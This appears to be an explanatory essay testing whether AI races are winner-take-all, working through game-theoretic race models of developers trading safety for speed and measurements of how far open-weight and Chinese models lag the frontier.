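# Is the AI race winner-take-all? Testing the assumption and what it does to risk estimates

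## What do AI race arguments assume about the winner's prize?

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build the most capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The racers include American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, and behind them the governments of the United States and China. What they build are models: programs whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters that a computer adjusts during training. The frontier is the set of the most capable models in existence at a given time, and a frontier model is one that belongs to it. (The public frontier leaves out models that developers have built but not released.)

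Arguments about the dangers of an AI race mostly assume that the race is close to winner-take-all, meaning that the first developer or state to arrive gets nearly the whole prize and keeps it. The prize is everything, in money or power, that a developer or state gains by arriving first instead of later. If returns are contested, rivals share these gains or soon compete them away. People who study the dangers of AI often worry about the race as much as about the technology, because they expect developers in a hurry to skimp on testing and on alignment, the work of making an AI system do what its designers intend. Much of the danger they predict depends on the winner-take-all assumption.

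### The argument in steps

1. Whoever first reaches some very high level of AI capability gains a large and lasting prize.
2. Rivals know this, or at least believe it.
3. A developer can buy speed by cutting safety: less testing, earlier deployment, fewer researchers and less computing power for alignment.
4. So each racer cuts for fear that another will, and the chance of a catastrophe rises.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the largest prize its usual name, a decisive strategic advantage. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a lead in technology and other resources big enough to bring "complete world domination". The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the lead required depends on the era, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that dominating the world may be much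 harder than threatening to destroy it.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the finance researcher David Tan states the assumption in its starkest form. Tan writes that in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do all the cognitive work that humans do, "the payoff structure is strictly winner-takes-all". The winner of an ordinary patent race gains a larger share of a market, but on Tan's account the first state with AGI would end the loser's sovereignty. A draft of the same paper, *The Suicide Region* (2025), therefore sets the second mover's payoff at about zero. Tan bases that figure on other writers' predictions about AGI, not on evidence about how long leads have lasted.

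*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) describes two ways that safety can make a developer lose its lead. Suppose a control method takes six months of extra work after the AI is otherwise functional. In a close race, the team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. Or suppose a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Then the careful team falls behind even if the safety mechanism took no time to install. Some officials openly accept the trade-off between safety and speed. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, quotes the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, on military AI: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

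The last step, from each racer's incentive to a worse outcome for all, uses game theory. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) assumes that the first AI will be very powerful and lets several teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. It then works out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each team, from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

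In an invented example, two developers compete for a prize worth 100, all of which goes to the winner. If both work carefully or both hurry, each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries, it always wins. But a winner that hurried has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Each developer can therefore expect 50 if both are careful and 40 if both hurry. One that hurries alone can expect 80, and its careful rival gets nothing. Hurrying is the better choice whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to hurry, although both would prefer mutual care. If the winner instead gets 55 and the loser 45, hurrying against a careful rival is worth only 44, less than the 50 from mutual care, so mutual care becomes an equilibrium too. Both hurrying remains an equilibrium because, against a rival that hurries, hurrying is worth 40 and care is worth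 36. Two developers who distrust each other can therefore still end up racing.

Tan argues that the risk of disaster does not deter states from racing, because a state that holds back still suffers if its rival's AI goes wrong. The harm therefore appears on both sides of the comparison between deploying and waiting, and cancels out. But Tan also finds that waiting regains some value once the second mover gets more than nothing, so the bleak result depends on assuming that the winner takes the whole prize.

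Other papers leave the size of the prize open. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states and uses a variable, W, for the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (arriving first brings no advantage) to 1 (winner-takes-all). W is one version of what later sections call the winner's margin, which is how much worse off a racer is if a rival wins safely. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats the contest for the prize as only one of several causes of racing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) says the premise may hold, but that it would fail if several actors arrived at nearly the same time, or if espionage, independent discovery and proliferation made the capability impossible to monopolize.

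The second step requires only that governments believe the winner takes all, because they have the same reason to hurry whether or not they are right. Arbel and Tokson suspect that talk of a race also helps create one, because each side sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more itself. Evidence that the prize is small would therefore show that racing is a mistake, but not that nobody will race. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, makes this distinction in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She says people are plainly racing, but it is not clear that going fast is good for them, even from a selfish point of view.

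### Why the same premise leads to opposite advice

If the winner takes everything, a race is dangerous and everyone should slow down. But losing is then also intolerable, so a racer that trusts its own caution more than its rival's has a reason to speed up. Tan calls this "benevolent preemption".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for winning in *Situational Awareness* (2024), in the chapter *the free world must prevail*. He argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed an Iraqi army of comparable size in a 100-hour ground war. With superintelligence, a lead of one to three years might give as large an advantage. If AI improved fast enough, a few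 months might be enough, and "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind".

Aschenbrenner concludes from this that the United States and its allies must win, and by a wide margin. They could use part of a two-year lead for safety, for instance by stopping for six months to work on alignment, but with only two months' lead they would race on regardless. On this view a treaty looks hopeless, because either side would gain too much by breaking it. Bostrom had similarly argued that a frontrunner far enough ahead can use a slower, safer system for a while without losing its lead.

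In the chapter, Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal American algorithms almost at will and match American capabilities, so today's lead is fragile. He also holds that a lead at superintelligence would be final. Both claims can be true only if something at that threshold makes a lead grow faster than secrets leak, and Aschenbrenner argues that AI that does AI research would have this effect. Without it, the leaks that keep the race close would also reduce the winner's prize.

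Softer versions of the advice come from companies in the race. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* (2026) argues that democracies must lead to shape the rules for AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). But as Bauschard (2026) recounts in *The Race to What?*, Amodei would let democracies slow down by no more than their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, which could otherwise "militarily dominate democracies". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He concedes that a company at the front pulls others towards better practices but also speeds up the whole field.

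Scott Alexander's essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticizes people who treat AI as just another technology when they dismiss alignment, but as a race the country must win when they oppose any delay. Alexander argues that if AI is like electricity or the car, a country that comes second can copy it and catch up. If AI can improve itself explosively, winning matters, but so does alignment, which would need far more attention than a rush allows. This criticism doesn't apply to Amodei and Aschenbrenner, who both take the danger seriously, but it fits much of the political talk about beating China.

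### Four claims in one phrase

"Winner-take-all" runs together four claims:

- the technical lead lasts;
- the market share lasts;
- the profits last;
- the lead becomes power over others.

The leader in a technology can keep its technical lead or grow rich without dominating its rivals. Arbel and Tokson count stealth aircraft among the few technologies in which a lead has held for decades, but Alexander points out that America's rivals still had planes, only slightly worse ones. Karl Benz and Henry Ford grew rich from cars and their companies still matter, but other carmakers now matter as much, and the balance of power between countries did not change.

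The assumed prize also depends on who is racing. A company's investors care about market share and profits, so a monopoly would satisfy them even if it posed no threat to any government. A state that fears subjugation cares about power, and it could have that fear even if every AI company lost money. Proof that AI is a poor business would therefore weaken the argument for a race between companies but barely affect the argument about states.

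#### The technical lead

A technical lead is the time between the leader reaching a capability and a follower matching it. Arbel and Tokson doubt that such leads last, because "AI knowledge is leaky". Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. A developer may also release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, so followers can start from a finished model.

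Lags that hold steady or grow from one major advance to the next would support the claim, especially if they do so after the leader has revealed that a new method works. Shrinking lags or frequent changes of leader would count against it. But unreleased models may be further ahead than released ones, and a lag of the same length matters more when progress speeds up, because capability then improves more each month.

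#### The market share

A leader may keep its customers after losing its technical edge. One reason is switching costs, which are the money, time or quality a customer loses by changing supplier. A firm that has built its software around one model must rewrite and retest that software to use another. Another reason is network effects, which make a product, such as the telephone, more valuable to each user as more people use it. Arbel and Tokson see few network effects in AI products.

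A large market share for the best model is weak evidence for or against the winner-take-all claim, since customers may simply be choosing quality. A stronger test is how long customers stay after a rival offers something better or cheaper. The claim gains support if they stay for years and fails if they leave within weeks.

#### The profits

A company can keep its market share and still lose its profits if it has to cut prices to keep customers. Commoditization occurs when rival products become such close substitutes that buyers choose on price, as they do with petrol. Open-weight models encourage this because any firm with suitable computers can sell access to the same model. Doubters think this is already happening. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) objects that the case for a decisive advantage "assumes a winner-take-all dynamic" while models are becoming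 commodities. Arbel and Tokson are more guarded, and grant that speed, cost or capability might still set one supplier's products apart.

Falling prices alone do not settle the matter, because the cost of running models can also fall. A price that stays far enough above running cost to pay for developing the next model, even after rivals have matched the product, would support the claim. A margin that disappears whenever a close substitute appears would refute it.

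#### Power over others

Some AI race arguments assume the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, and this is the most sharply disputed prize. Alexander traces the dispute to a difference between two kinds of technology. A country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even a brief American monopoly on them helped end a world war. Most technologies come in degrees, so a country two years behind has a somewhat worse version. AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if crossing some threshold set off runaway self-improvement.

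Even the US monopoly on atomic weapons is a doubtful precedent for world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, a 2014 reading group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it had the only atomic weapons. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also took part, and agreed that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, but otherwise, he wrote, "I don't see much reason to think of AI as exceptional". Arbel and Tokson argue that a military competition in AI does not end unless the leader uses its lead to disable the rival permanently, by conquest or a credible threat of annihilation.

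Bauschard asks what the argument leaves out: which capability the lead must be in, how large it must be, how long it must last, and how it would produce military domination. If a state gave way in a serious dispute because its rival had an AI capability it could not counter, and then failed to catch up, that would support the claim. Evidence against it would include states that trail by a year or more but still refuse demands and keep their deterrents working. However, resistance to a rival with weaker systems would not directly test Aschenbrenner's prediction, which concerns superintelligence.

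## How do race models turn a bigger prize into more danger?

In the hypothetical race between two developers, each with a choice of two speeds, mutual care became stable once the loser could expect 45 of the 100 units. Fuller models also vary the number of racers, the gap between them and the amount of safety they give up. In most of these models, disaster becomes more likely as the difference between winning and losing grows. But the formulas include other terms, and a contested market could change several of them at the same time.

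### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong and colleagues first circulated their model in 2013, and several later ones build on it. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

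In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. Their version of the winner's margin is e, which they call "enmity". A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Because the scale runs from disaster at 0 to victory at 1, e is what a team loses if a rival wins safely, divided by what it loses if there is a disaster. Suppose a company values winning at 100, a safe win by a rival at 40 and a disaster at 0. Then e is 60/100, or 0.6. If its directors come to value a disaster at −100, perhaps because they would die in it, e falls to 60/200, or 0.3, although the prize has not changed. A technology that made everyone richer, whoever built it, would also lower e. So a bigger prize adds danger in this model only if it goes mostly to the winner.

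The number μ describes how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With μ = 0.5, the most capable team possible is half a point ahead of the least capable, while any team can gain a full point by dropping all its precautions.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams are then in the same position and choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

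- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's victory, worth s(1 − e) to the team on average, with its own, worth s. The difference is se, so the team gains εse/μ.
- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. It therefore loses ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

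Adding teams raises the risk because it reduces each team's expected loss from cutting corners. A team with one chance in ten of winning has only one chance in ten that its own carelessness will matter. The gain from cutting corners does not depend on the number of teams, n.

With two teams and μ = 0.5, the risk is 75% at e = 1, 50% at e = 0.5 and zero at e = 0.25. At e = 0.25, the loser would keep three quarters of the value of winning, so neither team has a reason to cut corners.

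### How much the teams know

That happy result depends on ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams and μ = 0.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Winner's margin e | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
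| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, shrinking the prize hardly reduces the danger. A team at the bottom of the capability range almost never wins, so it risks almost nothing by dropping its precautions. The team just above it must then drop some of its own to stay ahead, and so on up the range. Even slight enmity between teams is enough to start this process. A team of capability x ends up with safety x/(en − e + 1), where n is the number of teams and e is the level of enmity.

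When all capabilities are public, only the leader and the runner-up matter. If the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and works at safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by working at a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once s is no more than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 20% at e = 1, 40% at e = 0.5 and 100% at e = 0.2.

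Armstrong and colleagues thought the case of total ignorance was close to reality because researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. That was reasonable in 2013. Developers can now test each other's models as soon as they are released, so the case in which capabilities are public is probably the better approximation, except for whatever rivals have not released.

### Offsetting a smaller prize

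In the no-information formula, e (the winner's margin) and n (the number of teams) appear only as a product. Halving the margin from 1 to 0.5 while doubling the number of teams from two to four therefore leaves the risk at 75%. With five teams and a margin of 0.5, the risk would be 80%, higher than in the two-team, winner-take-all race.

The result is similar when capabilities are public. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 and e = 1 chooses 20% safety, and halving both numbers, to 0.1 and 0.5, doesn't change that choice.

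Armstrong and colleagues treat e, n and Δ as separate quantities, but in a real market the same facts could change all three. If followers can copy a leader cheaply, the loser of a round loses less, so e is lower. Cheap copying also lets more companies compete and keeps them closer together. So there is no general way to tell from the model whether a contested market is safer.

More teams generally mean more danger, but extra teams can reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability level. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

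A longer lead may not always help either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of states that must decide when to deploy a risky technology, finds that a laggard waits to deploy until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak. A capable laggard facing a bitter enemy may deploy sooner, despite the risk.

### When luck helps decide the winner

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a number m, called decisiveness. The higher m is, the more likely a small lead is to win. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, a 73% chance at m = 10 and a 99% chance at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, as in the older model. As m approaches zero, neither side cuts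 safety at all, because speed gives no advantage.

A race for an enormous prize can be fairly safe if hurrying barely improves anyone's chances. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness, or how much hurrying improves the chance of winning, is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and rises as the best approach becomes clear. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast how long a bomb would take, and the United States spent heavily to build one.

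Luck also affects whether public information makes a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise it makes the race safer, because states often discover that they are too far apart for a race to make sense. Secrecy can hide such a gap and encourage a race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had four of these missiles, while it had 40 itself.

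### Racing or pausing

Governments may not be able to control safety as finely as these models assume. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure loosely based on surveys of researchers. A pausing state that wins runs no such risk. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. If there is one, both states get −C.

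Another number, σ, measures how much luck affects which of the two states reaches superintelligence first. The paper describes it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas one state always wins. σ is the inverse of what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness.

If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82% when σ = 0.1. With W = 1, pausing together is worth 0.5 to each state, and racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The two are equal when C is about 1.6. If the states think catastrophe is worse than that, each prefers to pause as long as the other does.

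Pausing while the rival races takes much more fear. The rival will probably win anyway, so a lone pause only cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, while the pausing state's chance of winning drops from 50% to 18%. It makes sense only if C is above about 8.9. The paper's formulas give these thresholds for equally capable states:

| Winner's margin W | Luck σ | C needed to pause beside a pausing rival | C needed to pause alone |
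|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Both states race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one. Between the thresholds, either outcome is stable, and the states need some way to trust each other. Cutting the winner's margin to 0.7 makes both a joint pause and a lone pause easier. Doubling the role of luck helps a joint pause as much and a lone pause far more, even though the winner still takes everything.

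A smaller prize can still leave the leader less willing to pause if the gap between the states also closes. Suppose W = 1 and one state leads by 0.2. The leader will pause alone once C passes 1.4, but the laggard will do so only once C passes 16.4. If the laggard then catches up completely while W falls to 0.7, both thresholds become 5.9, so the former laggard is readier to pause and the former leader is less ready.

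Making catastrophe worse in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has the same effect as making the prize more equal in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, because the winner's margin on that model's scale is e = W/(1 + C). Allowing catastrophes to cost more than victory is worth is therefore a smaller departure from the 2013 model than the paper suggests. On the same scale, two equal states can sustain a joint pause when e is below 0.39, and each will pause alone when e is below 0.10. The paper's real novelty is the all-or-nothing choice, which allows both racing and pausing to be stable.

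A "pause" in this model is closer to slow, very careful development than to a halt. A pausing state still competes, and it wins almost a fifth of the time against an equal rival that races. If pausing meant giving up any chance of winning, a state would never pause alone, however much it feared catastrophe, because its rival would be sure to win and the risk would stay at 15%.

### Why fear of disaster deters some racers and not others

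Catastrophe deters states in that model because pausing reduces its probability. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out because Tan assumes that the AI is equally likely to be safe whichever side deploys it. Tan calculates that each side will rush to deploy once the AI is worth more than I/((1 − 2S)π), where I is the cost of deployment, S is the follower's share of the prize, and π is the chance that the AI is safe. Compared with giving the follower nothing, giving it a quarter of the prize doubles that threshold, and giving it 40% multiplies the threshold by five. The incentive to go first disappears as the follower's share approaches half.

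*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organization RAND (2025), falls between the two. In its game, two countries choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of reaching AGI first.

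Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). Mutual restraint is stable only if c, the harm from the added danger, is larger than this gain. If A is 100, B is zero and x is 0.2, c must exceed 30. If B is 60 instead, c must exceed only 12. But a country whose rival accelerates will suffer c whatever it does, so it accelerates too. In this game, a smaller prize makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

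### Who bothers to compete

In the models discussed so far, the number of teams is an assumption. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) lets teams decide whether to enter. It models the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its own effort but only the winner gets the prize. Each team spends as much as it can to raise its chance of winning, provided it expects at least to break even. Its chance depends on its share of total spending, how good its technology is (a) and how hard the research is for it (b).

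If each unit of effort costs c, a team can break even only if the total effort of all teams is at most a/c − b. Suppose the prize is worth 1, effort costs 1 per unit and b is 0.2 for both teams. A strong team with a = 0.8 can break even at a total effort of up to 0.6, and a weaker team with a = 0.6 at up to 0.4. The strong team invests 0.6, so the weaker one can't cover its costs and stays out. The strong team then has a 60% chance of success, so its expected winnings are 0.6, the same as what it spends.

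Naudé and Dimitri conclude that there will never be very many serious competitors, which is reassuring if danger grows with the number of competitors. As evidence, they note that Amazon, IBM and Google held most of the recent American patents in machine learning. But patents turned out to be a poor guide to who would lead, since OpenAI was not among those companies.

The result also depends on the strong team caring only about winning. If it maximizes profit instead, it spends less, which makes it worthwhile for the weaker team to invest too. With the same numbers, the strong team invests 0.15 and the weaker one 0.25. Total spending falls by a third, but two teams are now racing, and the weaker one is slightly more likely to win.

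Naudé and Dimitri then add a second prize, for an AI that is useful but not dominant, and teams invest more. In other models, a better deal for the loser makes the race less intense. The difference is that only teams that invest in the all-pay contest can collect the second prize, so it rewards taking part, whereas a losing team in the 2013 model gets 1 − e however little it tried. Profits from second-rate AI models would be a prize of the first kind, while cheap access to someone else's safe AI would be closer to the payoff in the 2013 model.

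Competitors in the contest do not choose a level of safety separately, so the model cannot directly show how the second prize affects the risk of disaster. Naudé and Dimitri recommend second prizes to improve research, but they also say the extra investment makes a dominant AI more likely and public control more urgent.

### Income along the way

AI developers sell products long before they reach any final goal. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) therefore divides the race into rounds. In each round, two developers share an income of 4 from their current products, and the first to finish the last round also wins a prize of 10,000. Taking precautions costs 1 per round. A developer that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast but may have a setback that wipes out all its gains.

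In a race of 100 rounds, the final prize is worth 100 per round and ordinary income hardly matters. Two developers split the prize if they are both careful or both careless. Careless developers finish the race 1.5 times as fast, but each risks a setback that loses it everything. Both are better off if both are careful when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%.

Han and colleagues assume that developers copy whatever has worked best for others. Two careful developers each get half the prize, as do two careless ones, but a careless developer gets all of it against a careful rival. Careless developers also get their winnings sooner. Taking both kinds of rival together, caution does better only if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers become careless even though they would all gain from caution. More competitors widen this range,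 because a larger group is more likely to contain someone careless who wins.

If the race takes a million rounds, the final prize is worth a hundredth of a unit per round, so almost all of the payoff comes from current income. With the same numbers and no chance that anyone catches a careless developer, the corresponding range calculated from the payoffs is about 50% to 64%. The range is much narrower than in the short race, but it remains because faster developers also take a larger share of each round's income.

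When careless developers are likely to get caught, the problem in the long race can reverse, with developers taking more care than is in their interest. Han and colleagues therefore say that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking. But they measure welfare as the average of the developers' payoffs, which is a weak basis for policy on accidents that would also hurt everyone else.

A later version, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), drops the assumption that every developer competes equally with every other. It finds less carelessness when a few developers have many rivals and most have few, but almost no difference on a regular grid, where everyone has the same number of rivals. Researchers have also had language models play this kind of race game, as in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

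Abraham and colleagues reach a similar view of interim income in a repeated version of their game, where AGI may or may not arrive in each round. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, the returns from ordinary AI matter more, and countries can sustain restraint as long as those returns are higher when both hold back. Believing that AGI is close therefore makes restraint harder to sustain.

### What happens after someone wins

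Nearly all these models end when someone wins. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists the same assumption among its limitations, since a losing state might go on to build its own superintelligence. The repeated games also end when someone reaches AGI or wins the final prize. This assumption suits a race for a decisive strategic advantage, since a dominant winner could stop everyone else, but it fits a contested market poorly because the losers go on to launch their own systems.

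Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions affect the risk. This makes the race more dangerous, because some of the harm from a state's carelessness now falls in cases where its rival has won and the state has less to lose. In the two-team example with μ = 0.5 and no information, making both teams equally responsible for safety raises the risk from 75% to about 88% at e = 1, and from zero to about 13% at e = 0.25.

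*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race with no finish line, in which two firms choose their speed continuously, from a full stop to a maximum. Whenever the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster or the firms are more patient. But even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, there is still an equilibrium in which both race, so a race can be dangerous without a final prize.

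The models also take the winner's margin as given, using a single number, e or W, to represent everything that follows a victory, including how long the winner stays ahead and what it can charge while ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is one of the few attempts to calibrate such terms. If followers catch up within months, e may be small, but n will probably be larger and Δ smaller, and the safety of every follower's system will also matter.

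## How long does a lead at the frontier last?

How much a racer loses by coming second depends partly on how soon it can match the winner. Since 2024, the best open-weight and Chinese models have mostly taken between two and ten months to match the public frontier. The leading American companies have sometimes overtaken one another within weeks.

### Measuring a lag

A follower's lag can be measured as the time between the leader first reaching a given test score and the follower reaching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November 2026, and it scored 337 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. The first closed model (one outsiders can use only through its developer's service) to reach that level was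 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so Kimi was 64 days behind.

The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so the 64-day lag had reached 93 days by 3 December. A graph of the lag over time therefore has a sawtooth shape, and a study that measures the lag only on release days will report shorter lags than one that averages over the whole period.

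The 93-day lag also doesn't show how long the current leader will stay ahead, because a lag can be measured only after an open-weight model catches up. By December the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368, and no open-weight model had matched it, so we can't yet know how long its lead will last.

### Three months, four months or seven

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch found that open-weight models had taken an average of 3.5 months to match closed models' scores (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). It counted two models as level if the difference in their scores was within statistical noise. By this rule, an open-weight model from DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 after 14 months, scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126.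 For a few weeks in 2024 there was no lag, because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model.

Epoch AI measured the lag again in May 2026, using a different method, and found that open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. This test is lenient, since a model that is probably a bit worse than an old leader still counts as having caught up. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag becomes six months. The difference in scores also suggests a longer lag. Open-weight models trailed by eight points on average, which is almost seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds the frontier has gained since September 2024.

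Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

Chinese models are seven months behind and open-weight models only three, which is surprising because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Meta explains part of the difference, because its Llama models were open-weight but American. Another part probably comes from how the lags are averaged. The October 2025 study gives equal weight to each point on the scale, whereas the comparison of countries gives equal weight to each day, so the long wait for a match to GPT-4 counts for more there. I would not read much into a difference of two or three months between studies with such different rules.

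The lag in a single field can differ from the general one. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The leading models had by then reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

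### Why the choice of test matters

A comparison of 17 benchmarks in 2026 found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The most likely reason is that developers can download public tests and train their models on the questions, or on thousands of similar ones, perhaps without meaning to. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models do this more than developers of closed models.

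However, the private figure may be a little too high. Some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these copies sometimes perform worse than the original. A few of the private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of one, which may have helped closed models reach high scores early.

The lag also tends to be larger on long tasks than on short questions. METR, a testing organization, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, managed tasks of about an hour, roughly the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier.

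Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar difference within cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on 70 short tests of particular skills. On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, the model was nearly seven months behind. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated attacks than short tests. AISI also can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a step or because it lost track of what it was doing.

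The gap may be even harder to close on real work. Mantell and Stewart describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. So the private benchmarks and long tasks are probably the better guide for a customer who wants a model to do a day's work unsupervised.

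### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these lags start from the day a model becomes public, and developers don't release everything they have. Anthropic's Mythos, which is good at finding software flaws and combining them into attacks, became known in March 2026. At the end of May, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was still limiting access to selected users so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first.

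The true lag is the public lag, plus the time the leader kept its model private, minus the time the follower kept its own model private. Suppose that Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.1 for 60 days before releasing it and that Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro for 30. (Both numbers are invented.) With a public lag of 64 days, the true lag would be 64 + 60 − 30 = 94 days, about 50% longer.

The leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Epoch AI expects this to make its figures too low. Followers have delays too. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 but planned to publish the weights only at the end of the month, and Raschka counts from the release of the weights.

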